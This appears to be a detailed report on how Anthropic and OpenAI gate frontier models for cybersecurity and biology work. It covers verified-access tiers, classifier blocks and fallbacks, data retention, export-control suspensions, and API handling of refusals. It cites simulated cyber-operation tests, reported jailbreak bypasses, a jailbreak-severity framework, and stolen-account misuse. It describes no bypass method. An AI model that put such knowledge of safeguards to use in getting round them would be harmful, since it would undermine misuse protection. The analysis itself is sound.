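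Anthropic tested the tiers' effect by having Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated multi-stage cyber operations five times each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that without CVP, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and the model completed four. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34.

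That last result, 68%, is almost the same as the 67.6% Anthropic reports for Opus 5.5 on this benchmark with no safeguards. For this kind of work, Red Team Access seems to remove nearly all of the classifier's protection, leaving vetting and monitoring to prevent misuse. Some blocks remain on more extreme actions, such as deploying ransomware.

The test is less informative about Defense Access, because that tier isn't supposed to allow attacks. A team that analyses malware would want to know how often the classifier interrupts that work. Anthropic warns that approved users in every tier may still see blocks on work their tier allows.

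Like OpenAI, Anthropic requires an administrator to turn the access on in most of its business products. An organisation can then lose it through a small administrative mistake. Every administrator counts towards the limit of 75 users for Red Team Access, and if an organisation exceeds the limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose CVP access. A company with 72 testers and four other administrators would be one over the limit, and its testers would get the public safeguards until somebody removed a user.

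Anthropic is slightly more open than OpenAI to customer-facing use. With separate approval, a security firm's staff can use Claude for a client if the client sees only finished work that the staff have reviewed. A firm with Defense Access can also apply to offer a product in which customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. The hospital firm's question box for pharmacists would be one of these, and CVP wouldn't help the pharmacists anyway because it leaves the biology safeguards in place.

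### Access for life scientists

In August 2026, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists. Laboratory heads could register once the company had verified their position. But Anthropic said that biologists and chemists who joined would still have to use Opus for professional research, because Fable would continue to block it. Proving that they were scientists qualified them for a discount but not for wider access, which suggests that verifying identity is the easier part of vetting users in biology.

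Researchers get the wider access through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives them Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and development. All other safeguards stay in place, so a biotech company whose security team wants fewer blocks also needs CVP. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled only its first participants by September. By November, researchers could apply through it for access to Mythos 5.2.

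OpenAI's equivalent is harder to join. OpenAI assesses each institution's biosafety controls, security and intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks anything associated with weaponisation. Institutions request an application through their OpenAI account representative. A small laboratory that pays for a few subscriptions by card may not have a representative, and so may be unable to apply.

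### Giving up privacy for access

Approved users get wider access partly in exchange for their data. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic thinks it can detect serious misuse by looking at one request at a time. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question is normal for a defender, but together they may be the early steps of an attack.

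This is Anthropic's reason for the 30-day retention rule it introduced with Fable 5 in June. Anthropic pointed out that the rule changed nothing for most organisations, because it affected only those with zero data retention. Those tended to be the firms with the most sensitive data. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an earlier application form for CVP, had already kept some of them out of verified access by excluding organisations with zero data retention.

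Banks, healthcare providers and law firms said they couldn't adopt the models. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes this to privacy frameworks and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The regulation doesn't ban all such storage, so the practical objection in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* is more convincing. A firm that lets another vendor store its data may have to notify its customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules. The same article notes that Anthropic has explained why it needs to keep data for some time, but not why it needs 30 days.

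In September, Anthropic announced an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which keeps prompts and answers in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a moving window of recent traffic for signs of misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or the use of a stolen login. They send any alert to the customer, whose staff investigate it. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, no Anthropic employee has to read the data.

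Anthropic says this is as private as zero data retention. Customers still have to store the data but can decide where, as The Stack reports. CX Today's headline is less precise and implies that the requirement is gone. A hospital firm worried about leaks will have a new collection of confidential prompts to protect. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and needs staff to handle the alerts.

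EFS works well when the customer is the victim. A bank's security team will want to know if someone has stolen an employee's login, and can call the employee to check. If the customer's own staff are behind the misuse, the alert may go to the people responsible or to colleagues who would prefer not to act on it. Stopping the misuse would then depend on what Anthropic's automated systems can do without human review. Anthropic can reduce this risk by choosing carefully who gets EFS, but that makes the initial vetting even more important.

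The system was still not generally available in November. Until it is, CVP customers who already have zero data retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2 if Anthropic considers them eligible. OpenAI approves zero data retention and Daybreak separately. An organisation that wants both GPT-6 Cyber and zero data retention has to set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing, which is probably the system it previewed in August.

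Individuals don't get these alternatives, because the June rule still applies to subscribers who aren't enterprise customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. If an independent researcher finds a serious flaw, a description of it therefore stays on Anthropic's servers for 30 days, while a bank doing the same work may keep it in its own cloud.

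### Do the checks justify fewer blocks?

Giving verified users wider access makes statistical sense because harmful requests can be rarer among them. In the earlier example, 100 of a million requests were harmful, and the classifier blocked about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one it caught. Suppose a check keeps out nine in ten attackers, so that only ten of a million requests from verified users are harmful. The same classifier would then block more than 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful one it caught. If 105 was about the most the provider would accept, it should raise the blocking threshold for verified users.

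The argument depends on the check keeping attackers out, which an identity check does only indirectly. It deters people who don't want their name attached to an attack, and it lets the provider ban a person instead of an email address. A dishonest employee of a real company can still pass. The provider also can't see whether the employee's boss authorised each test, so it has to rely on the company's word.

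There is some evidence that wider access helps defenders. Help Net Security reports that Glasswing partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026. This is Anthropic's count, and it doesn't show how many flaws the partners would have found with a weaker model or how many they have fixed. Even if they would eventually have found most of them anyway, finding them months sooner is a large gain. But the partners were a selected group of organisations, so a small firm shouldn't expect similar results from Defense Access.

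The case for wider access is weaker in biology, where nobody can consent to the risk and a researcher's good reputation doesn't make a published or stolen method any safer. That is a reason to verify laboratories as well as people, as OpenAI does when it considers an institution's biosafety and security. A broad programme for biologists therefore also needs stronger justification than one for penetration testers.

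### Who is left out

Independent researchers can get Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, and some get it quickly. According to AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, Claude blocked one researcher in the morning and Anthropic approved them within three hours. The newsletter suggests that Anthropic looks for public work tied to an organisation, such as conference talks or credits for named flaws, but this is a guess from a few early cases under the old single-level programme. If it is right, the check favours people who are already well known. Someone who has spent ten years defending a bank under a confidentiality agreement may have no public work to show.

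The harder limit is on what individuals can do once approved. The researcher from the earlier example, who found a flaw in an open-source library and needed to convince its volunteers, can use Defense Access to confirm that the flaw is real. But writing the exploit is Red Team work, and she needs an organisation for that. She might register a company and use a CVE credit in its name, but she would also need controls such as background checks and company-managed devices. Those controls are normal at a large firm but make little sense for one person working at home.

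Researchers outside the United States have faced more uncertainty. Before June, Anthropic had been extending Glasswing to organisations in more than fifteen countries. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company cut off everyone because it couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*.

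Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 to US organisations that run critical infrastructure. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* cites a report of more than 100 such organisations. Mythos 5.1 was also available only to US organisations at first, while Anthropic worked with the government to widen access. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region.

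Better verification could make such an order less disruptive for Americans, because a provider that knew its users' nationality could cut off only the foreign ones. A hospital in Spain that relies on the same model would still lose access, although its security team has the same need to defend patients' records. The government's concern about foreign attackers is legitimate, but nationality is only a rough guide to who is an attacker, especially among organisations that have already passed a check.

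### Stolen accounts

An account with relaxed safeguards is more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one, because a stolen login gives an attacker access without having to pass the identity check or find a jailbreak. Anthropic has seen misuse involving stolen business credentials. This misuse is hard to spot because each request can look ordinary by itself.

This is why both companies ask for more than a password. For Defense Access, organisations must replace their API keys (the passwords that software uses) at least every seven days. A stolen key would stop working within a week, but a thief could do harm well before then with a model that can write an exploit in under an hour. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic no longer allows long-lived keys for this tier and recommends a system that gives software short-lived credentials instead. In its developer console, organisations in the two higher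 tiers must already turn API keys off.

These measures seem worth the trouble for anyone whose model can write working exploits, but they add to what a small team must set up before it can start. OpenAI's hardware keys are cheap, but a user who loses every login method has to start recovery with a saved code and wait 48 hours. Without the code, the user may lose the account permanently.

### When the provider gets it wrong

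In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a researcher at a large company said OpenAI had rejected his application even though Persona had confirmed his identity. Support staff told him they couldn't override the result or give a reason, and that the programme didn't allow retries or appeals. A colleague on the same team gained access after trying several devices, and Anthropic had approved the researcher at once. He suspected a software bug that began when he mistakenly applied as an organisation. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had a reason it couldn't share, but he had no way to find out.

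OpenAI now lets some applicants try again, although its support staff still can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it. It also found a technical error in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It apologised and asked those users to reapply under the current rules, but didn't guarantee that they would regain access. A researcher could therefore lose access in the middle of an investigation because of OpenAI's mistake and have to qualify again.

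Keeping the details of the checks secret is reasonable, since a fraudster could use them to prepare a better application, but it doesn't justify refusing an appeal. Staff could look at the evidence again and correct an obvious mistake without telling the applicant how the check works. Anthropic's process is fairer because it lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days and publishes much of the evidence it wants. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

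*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares CVP to banks' "know your customer" checks. Banks learn what a customer normally does so that they can spot unusual activity, and they look more closely at risky customers. Helton can't tell whether Anthropic checks its customers out of concern for safety or to protect itself from liability. The law sets many of the rules for a bank's checks, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI mostly write their own rules and judge whether a customer has broken them. The researcher whom OpenAI turned away could keep working mainly because a competitor ran a similar programme and had let him in.

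## Changing restrictions after customers have built on a model

A firm that specifies "claude-fable-5" in its software locks in, at most, the model's weights. Anthropic can still change the classifiers, the model that takes over after a block, and the rules on who may use the service, all without changing the name. It did so several times in Fable 5's first few months.

| Date in 2026 | What changed under the name Fable 5 | Who decided |
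|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Release, with Opus 4.8 answering blocked requests | Anthropic |
| Mid-June | The hidden safeguard on AI research became a visible fallback | Anthropic, after complaints |
| 12 June | All access stopped | The US government for foreign nationals, Anthropic for everyone else |
| 1 July | Access returned with a stricter cyber classifier | Both |
| Late July or early August | Opus 5 became the biology fallback | Anthropic |
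| 6 August | A narrower biology classifier arrived on Anthropic's own platforms | Anthropic |
| September | Eligible customers could have zero data retention | Anthropic |

Anthropic presented none of these as a change to the model itself. But a firm that ran the same tests on 10 June and 10 August could have found that more of its coding requests were blocked in August and far fewer of its health questions were. It could also have found a different model answering some of the requests that were still blocked.

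### New fallback models and shifting aliases

In June, blocked requests in both biology and cybersecurity went to Opus 4.8. By 7 August, Anthropic had named Opus 5 as the fallback for biology, while blocked cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8. Help Net Security reports the same split for Fable 5.2 in November. Anthropic probably didn't use Opus 5 for cybersecurity because it is too good at attacks; it wrote working exploits in about half its trials on the Firefox test.

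Opus 5 is the newer model, so most customers probably got better answers from the switch. But if the hospital software firm had spent June checking how Opus 4.8 handles pharmacists' questions, its results would have been out of date by August, because those questions no longer went to that model.

The cyber fallback may also have to change. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the earliest possible retirement dates as 28 May 2027 for Opus 4.8 and 9 November 2027 for Fable 5.2. If both retire on those dates, Fable 5.2 will need a different cyber fallback for its last five months.

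At OpenAI, the model name a customer requests may be an *alias*, a name that the provider points at one model and can later point at another. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns developers that the model an alias points to "can change and depends on your approved access." Two projects can therefore request the same name and reach different models, and the model either project reaches may later change.

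A customer can also lose access because of what its users do. If suspicious cyber activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to the models it rates High or Critical. A firm that hasn't given each end user a safety identifier may lose access for its whole organisation. OpenAI mentions a seven-day period and tells customers who need access back sooner to contact support. It says its systems are "still being calibrated", so legitimate security work may sometimes trigger them.

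### One model name on several clouds

Many businesses buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, often because their data is already there. Anthropic introduced the narrower biology classifier on 6 August only in Claude's apps and on its own developer platform. Its help page listed Amazon Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS, Google Cloud Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry as "to follow".

A patient's question about a cholesterol result could therefore be answered by Fable 5 at one hospital and blocked at another, only because the second hospital bought the model through Bedrock. The difference could also mislead a firm that tested its product on Anthropic's platform and then ran it on Google's, because the product would behave differently for users than it had in testing.

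In late October, the help page also covered Fable 5.1 but still had the words "to follow". Either some cloud platforms were more than two months behind or nobody had updated the page. A customer couldn't tell which without sending test questions.

The cloud companies account for only part of the delay. Anthropic itself operates Claude Platform on AWS and the Foundry service, according to its deprecation page, and both were on the waiting list. Customers therefore can't tell which classifier they have by knowing who runs the platform.

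A delay like this does less harm when the new classifier is looser, because the customers who wait only keep the blocks they already had. If the new classifier fixes a serious flaw, attackers can keep exploiting that flaw on the slowest cloud platform until the update arrives. The provider then has a strong reason to update every platform together or, if it can't, to suspend the model on the slow ones.

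### The 18 days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21pm Eastern time that Friday, it received a government directive to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer that evening. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on its own platforms the next day, but customers who used it through cloud providers waited longer.

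The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, issued the order under export control law, which lets a government require a licence before a company supplies sensitive technology to foreigners. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. US law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter that ended the restrictions, under which exports of the two models, including deemed exports, no longer needed a licence.

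Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, explained the order to customers, said that all other Claude models would keep working, and apologised. It promised more details within 24 hours but gave no date for the suspended models' return. Anthropic could say little more because the government hadn't explained its concern in detail in its letter. The company understood the concern to be a jailbreak and argued that a narrow one shouldn't lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

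Three separate decisions explain why Fable 5 disappeared for customers and then came back more cautious. The government decided that foreigners must lose access. Anthropic couldn't check nationality, so it had little real choice but to suspend access for Americans too. It then trained the stricter cyber classifier while working closely with the government, although it considered the reported bypass minor.

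That classifier is the hardest of the three to attribute. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had to make several security commitments before the government lifted the controls. Anthropic might have made a smaller or slower change if it had been free to decide alone. A provider can promise customers notice of its own decisions, but it can't promise to delay obeying an export order.

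A second provider would have been only a partial defence, because the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). An older model, Opus 4.8, was the safer backup in June because it kept working throughout. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies that use AI to consider whether they need internal controls based on their users' nationality. Such controls might let some staff keep using a model during a similar order, if the provider accepted the customer's checks.

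### What the contracts promise

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Every retirement date it set in 2026 came 60 to 62 days after the announcement, so customers have reason to plan for the minimum. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice, with a footnote attached, and guaranteed that a model would stay available until a set date at least a year after launch. On the current page, Anthropic calls its retirement dates "tentative".

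The policy covers only retirement. It lists Fable 5 as active, with retirement no earlier than 9 June 2027. Both were also true in June 2026, when customers couldn't use the model for about 18 of its first 22 days.

Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let the company change or end a verified access programme, or one customer's place in it, "with notice, if any", as the programme's own terms provide. Anthropic can also designate a model as a "Covered Model", which lets it keep and review a customer's data even under a zero data retention agreement. For customers on cloud marketplaces, the terms also state that Anthropic isn't responsible for those platforms and that changes to them may materially affect the service.

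ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in the main contract that lets Anthropic suspend access if it reasonably believes that there is a risk to the service, that the customer has broken certain rules, or that the law prohibits supplying the customer. Anthropic must give 30 days' notice to end a contract for convenience, but it can end one immediately if it believes that the law forbids the service.

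The June order is a good match for the legal ground when a customer has foreign staff. The match is weaker for a firm whose users were all American, because the order didn't forbid supplying Americans. Anthropic could reply that it couldn't know who the users were, and that the clause requires only a reasonable belief.

The duty of notice in Anthropic's deprecation policy and Service Specific Terms covers only retirement, so they don't require Anthropic to give notice before safety changes such as retraining a classifier or choosing a new fallback. OpenAI's page on cybersecurity checks likewise warns that aliases and access can change, but OpenAI doesn't promise there to say when.

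An uptime guarantee wouldn't protect customers much from new restrictions. When Fable blocks an API request and the developer hasn't set up a fallback, the server returns code 200, the standard web code for success, along with a reason for stopping. That request would count as a success under a service-level agreement that counts only server errors. A new classifier could block half of a laboratory's questions while the service still met a 99.9% availability target.

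Legislation could require disclosure even if the contract doesn't. European customers should ask their lawyers whether the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models cover a retrained classifier, and whether any required disclosure must go to customers or only to regulators.

### Warning customers without warning attackers

A provider has a good reason to act without notice when someone finds a way past its safeguards. If it announces a fix two weeks ahead, attackers learn that the weakness exists and how long they have to use it. When the weakness gives real help with a serious attack, preventing its use matters more than keeping the service stable for customers.

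Many holes are less serious than that, and Anthropic has proposed a way to rank them. Its draft framework, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how much ability it adds beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily people can find it

Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe class of jailbreaks, such as one that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. The same severity scores could determine how much notice customers get, from none for a severe jailbreak to a week or two for a minor one.

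By Anthropic's account, the bypass that Amazon reported would have scored low on the first two points, because it exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. It might have scored higher on ease, since it seems to have involved little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. On balance, two weeks' notice would probably have been safe. But Fable 5 was already offline, and a notice period would have kept it offline longer. The day before the model returned, Anthropic told customers that the new classifier would flag more harmless coding requests, though it didn't say how many more.

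Advance notice is easier to give when a restriction is being loosened, because an attacker gains very little from learning that Fable will soon answer questions about lab results. Even so, Anthropic published its post about the new biology classifier on 7 August, a day after the change. The hospital firm that relied on blocks to send microbiology questions to a specialist would have learned of the change only after Fable had started answering those questions.

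A provider that loosens a classifier could release the new version at once and let customers keep the old one for a month by asking for a dated version. Making everyone wait would be a poor solution, because most customers want the wrongful blocks to stop as soon as possible. Keeping the old classifier available is safe because it is the stricter one. The same approach wouldn't work for a tightening, since attackers would ask for the old version.

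Anthropic already uses dated versions for the format of API requests. In the version dated 21 October 2026, Anthropic removed three settings that control how much a model's wording varies, and requests using that version get an error if they include any of them. On earlier versions, those settings cause an error only when a request to a newer model gives them non-default values. Keeping dated versions of classifiers would cost more, because Anthropic would have to run two side by side, but a month's overlap seems affordable since the classifiers add so little to the cost of running the model.

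A public change log would take even less work. It could give the date of each change, the platforms it has reached, the subject, whether the rule became tighter or looser, and the current fallback model. The date in brackets on Anthropic's help page is a start, but customers have to find the page and notice that it has changed. An attacker could learn most of what the log contains from a few test requests. For an urgent fix, the provider could wait to publish the entry until the change has reached every platform.

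Customers would get the most from a *test endpoint*, an address where they could try the next classifier before it goes live, but an attacker could use it to practise getting past the classifier. It would be safer for the provider to run the test itself. Anthropic already stores most Fable traffic for 30 days, so it could run a new classifier over a large customer's recent requests and report that, say, 40 of last month's 10,000 would now be blocked and 300 would no longer be. The hospital firm would then know before the change how many questions its specialist would stop seeing, and an attacker would learn nothing about requests they hadn't already sent. This wouldn't work for customers with zero data retention, and Anthropic might need permission to use the stored data in this way.

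## Building software on a model that may decline a request

The hospital software firm can't predict which of its users' questions Fable will block, so its software should treat a block as an ordinary result, as an online shop treats a declined card. The software has to detect the block, decide what to do next, record which model answered, tell the user, and control the cost. Anthropic and OpenAI signal blocks so differently that code written for one won't recognise a block from the other.

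### Detecting a block

When Anthropic's API blocks a request, it returns the success code 200 and sets the `stop_reason` field to `refusal`. Anthropic's current developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, warns that monitoring based on error rates misses these responses.

A category field gives the policy area behind the block:

| Category | What it covers | Charge for a block before any output |
|---|---|---|
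| `cyber` | Malware and exploit development | No |
| `bio` | Dangerous laboratory methods | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Developing competing AI models | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Getting the model to reproduce its internal reasoning | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Other areas of the usage policy | No |

Some blocks have no category, so the program should check `stop_reason` first and use the category only to decide how to respond. Anthropic also sends a plain-English explanation, which software should display but not search for keywords, because the wording can change.

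The `reasoning_extraction` category can block requests from developers whose users have done nothing unusual. Suppose the hospital firm's template asks for every answer in two parts, "recommendation" and "reasoning", so that pharmacists can check the logic. Anthropic lists a reasoning field like this among the common causes of a block. It recommends no fallback for this category, so the firm has to change the template, for instance by asking for the evidence behind each recommendation instead.

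Model refusals are harder to detect. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, they arrive as standard text, so a program will treat "I can't help with that" as a normal answer. But *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, June 2026) had told developers that these refusals also carry the `refusal` stop reason. The safest way to handle both cases is to check the stop reason and have someone review a sample of apparently normal answers.

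Other products and tools report refusals differently. If a firm sends requests in a batch, Anthropic marks a refused item as "succeeded". In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, a refused turn can end with the reason `end_turn`, so the program must also check a second field to avoid treating the turn as finished work. Inspect, a testing framework from UK AISI, changes the stop reason to `content_filter`.

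OpenAI's API returns an error with the code `cyber_policy`. Ordinary error handling will catch it but may handle it badly, because many programs automatically resend a failed request as if the fault were temporary. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI also acts on individual requests, and the error can arrive mid-answer.

OpenAI may also delay an answer while it runs another check. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, which covers biology and chemistry, suggests showing users a loading spinner. A program with a short time limit could treat the delay as an outage and resend the suspicious-looking request several times.

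### Setting up a fallback

Developers opt in to a fallback on Anthropic's API by adding a `fallbacks` setting to the request. Its value is either "default" or a list of up to three models to try in order. With "default", Anthropic chooses the model based on the category of the block. For Fable 5.1, developers can list Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

The default is convenient, but it lets Anthropic change the fallback without any change to the customer's code. Anthropic doesn't publish machine-readable routing for each model, so a program can only identify the model it got from the response. The hospital firm should list the model it has tested, even though it will have to update the list when Anthropic retires that model.

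Bricken and colleagues stress that the setting can't be turned on for a whole account, so every request has to include it. Developers often forget this in code that builds its own requests, such as the code behind a retry button. A pharmacist could get a good answer from Opus, click "try again" for a shorter version, and get no answer because the second request lacks the setting.

The setting covers only classifier blocks, so the customer still gets the ordinary error if Fable is overloaded. If the fallback model has reached its rate limit, the customer gets the original refusal, with the name of a model to try directly. A firm therefore needs enough spare capacity on Opus to handle a sudden rise in blocks, such as the one that followed the stricter cyber classifier in July.

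Some cloud platforms don't support the setting. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains that Amazon Bedrock rejects the header that turns it on. Bedrock customers can use Anthropic's software library, which retries the request from the customer's side, or write the retry themselves.

After a model declines a request, resending the same text to it usually fails again. A new question may also fail if the blocked text is still in the conversation. Anthropic advises developers to retry on a different model or remove the blocked text.

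Developers using OpenAI's models have to write their own code to handle an error. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* advises trying a narrower request that focuses on defence or safety and leaves out unnecessary detail, but warns that rewording may not help. This advice is reasonable for a person typing requests, but a program that automatically reworded blocked requests would look very much like someone searching for a jailbreak.

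### Later turns, half-finished answers and subagents

For about an hour after a conversation falls back, Anthropic sends its requests straight to the model that answered. This saves the time and cost of a block on every turn. But unrelated questions later in the conversation will probably go to Opus too, as they do in Anthropic's apps, so a user who wants Fable back should start a new conversation without the blocked text. The firm also can't rely on this routing, because Anthropic warns that Fable may receive a later turn at any time.

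A block can also interrupt an answer partway through. If there is no fallback model, the developer should discard the partial answer. If there is one and the software streams the answer, showing text as the model writes it, the fallback model continues from the text already on the screen, so two models write one reply. If the software waits for the complete answer, Anthropic drops the first model's part and the fallback model starts again.

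Waiting for the complete answer seems safer for clinical questions. The hospital firm may have tested Fable and Opus separately, but it probably has not tested answers that Fable began and Opus finished.

The most dangerous thing to keep from an interrupted answer is a *tool call*, a structured message requesting an action from the customer's software. If a block cuts the message short, a strict program will reject it as malformed, but a more lenient one might add the missing bracket and act on it. An order for 500 vials that broke off after the second digit would become an order for 50. Anthropic tells developers to drop any of these tool calls that came before the switch to another model.

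A retry that starts from the beginning may repeat actions that were already completed. If it repeats web searches, Anthropic will charge for them again. It may also repeat calls to the customer's own tools, so an agent that had emailed a supplier before the block might email them twice. The software should keep a record of completed actions and check it before each action in a retry.

Large jobs often use *subagents*, separate runs of a model that each handle part of the work. A fallback setting on the main agent doesn't apply to model calls that its tools make, so each subagent needs its own setting. When a classifier blocks one subagent, only that one moves to Opus. A report with 20 sections could have 19 from Fable and one from Opus, and the main agent may combine them without a note that one came from a different model. A classifier can also block several subagents in the same turn, so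 a limit of one retry per turn would leave some without an answer.

### Recording which model answered

Many programs log the model they requested. After a fallback, that log is wrong, so the hospital firm would blame Fable for mistakes that Opus made. The response's `model` field gives the name of the model that answered, but a streamed response sends this name at the start, so it is out of date if the answer is blocked later.

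Anthropic also inserts a marker where one model hands over to another. Later turns that go straight to the fallback model have no marker, because no handover took place. The reliable record is the `usage.iterations` list, which arrives with the finished response and has an entry for every model that ran.

Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately, with an alert if the two numbers differ. This alert can miss unanswered requests if the fallback count includes later turns that go directly to the fallback model. Suppose Fable blocks 100 requests, Opus answers 80 of them, and 20 later turns go directly to Opus. Both totals are 100, so the alert doesn't go off, although 20 requests went unanswered. Counting the direct turns separately would reveal the problem.

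The program can use the same record to tell the user which model answered. This matters most when two models wrote parts of the same reply, and the program should then mark where the second model took over.

### What a blocked request costs

In June 2026, Anthropic did not charge for requests blocked before the model produced any output. Since September, it has charged the normal input price for such requests when they are blocked under biology or the other two categories marked in the table above.

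A biology request of 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words, could be a question about a large set of laboratory documents. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists input at $10 per million tokens for Fable 5 and $5 for Opus 5, so the input would cost $1 on Fable 5 and $0.50 on Opus 5. Opus 4.8, the biology fallback in June, costs the same as Opus 5, so the change of fallback doesn't affect the comparison.

The price also depends on *prompt caching*, in which the provider keeps text it has already processed and charges less to reuse it. Reading cached text costs a tenth of the normal input price on these three models. Anthropic gives a credit so customers don't pay to cache the same conversation again on Opus.

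| Input cost of one blocked request | June rules | Rules since September |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing cached:** blocked attempt on Fable 5 | $0 | $1.00 |
| Retry on Opus | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| *Total* | *$0.50* | *$1.50* |
| **Everything cached:** blocked attempt on Fable 5 | $0 | $0.10 |
| Retry on Opus, with the credit | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| *Total* | *$0.05* | *$0.15* |

The input cost triples in both cases. A 2,000-token answer from Opus adds five cents under either set of rules. A firm without a fallback now pays a dollar for the uncached request and gets no answer.

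Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a lower input price of $8 per million tokens, which would reduce the uncached total to $1.30.

Anthropic applies the credit automatically if the customer uses its built-in fallback or its software library. Developers who write their own retry code have to send back a token from the refusal within five minutes, along with exactly the same prompt. If they miss the deadline and cache the conversation on Opus again, the retry in the cached example costs about $0.63 instead of $0.05.

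Anthropic still doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests that are blocked before any output. If a request in any category is blocked partway through the answer, Anthropic charges for the whole input and the output so far. A cybersecurity request blocked on the last line of the answer can therefore cost as much as one that succeeds.

These rules make it easy to miscalculate spending. The main token count in a response covers only the model that answered, so in the uncached example, a cost report based on it would show $0.50 instead of $1.50. Adding up every attempt in `usage.iterations` gives the right total for biology but too much for cybersecurity, because the list includes attempts that Anthropic didn't charge for. An accurate report also needs the category of each block.

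Sending later turns straight to Opus matters more under the new rules. If the user asks ten more questions about the same uncached documents, a program that tries Fable first each time could spend another $10 on blocked attempts.

### How rare blocks add up over a long task

An agent that rewrites a large program may send hundreds of requests. Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of a block. The chance that a step goes through is 0.999, so the chance that all 500 steps of a task go through is 0.999^500, or about 61%. The task therefore meets at least one block with probability

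1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%.

Help Net Security reported a 55% overall drop in blocks for Fable 5.2. If the chance of a block at each step fell by the same proportion, the chance of at least one block in 500 steps would fall from 39% to about 20%. Larger jobs would still be blocked regularly. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, and a thousand subagents taking ten steps each would trigger about ten blocks at the original rate.

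If the software restarts the whole task after every block, it will need about 649 steps on average to complete 500 in a row, which is 30% more work. Saving progress after each step would avoid nearly all of the extra work.

These calculations assume that a block at one step doesn't make a block at the next step any more or less likely. In practice, blocks cluster by subject. Suppose 5% of a firm's tasks involve security and have a 2% chance of a block per step, while the rest have none. The average is still 0.1% per step, but nearly every security task is blocked at some point, so about 5% of all tasks are affected instead of 39%. Restarting a blocked task will almost certainly lead to another block.

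There is some evidence that safeguard interventions cluster. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher who tested Fable 5 at launch, found that it handed every turn of real, authorised exploitation work to Opus 4.8, according to Information Age's *Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public*. OpenAI warned in June that after many risky-looking requests, it might temporarily run extra checks on everything an account sent to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, including requests unrelated to biology or security. Further risky-looking requests could extend the checks, so a program that keeps resending a flagged request may slow down the whole account.

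A firm should therefore measure the share of its tasks that are blocked at least once for each kind of work. The 39% figure is a reason to plan for blocks, but it is a poor forecast for any particular customer.

### When one user can cut off everyone else

OpenAI's temporary limits on suspicious cyber activity can affect people who never sent a suspicious request. If the hospital firm sends all its users' requests without identifying which user sent each one, misuse of one employee's stolen login could cut off every hospital the firm serves.

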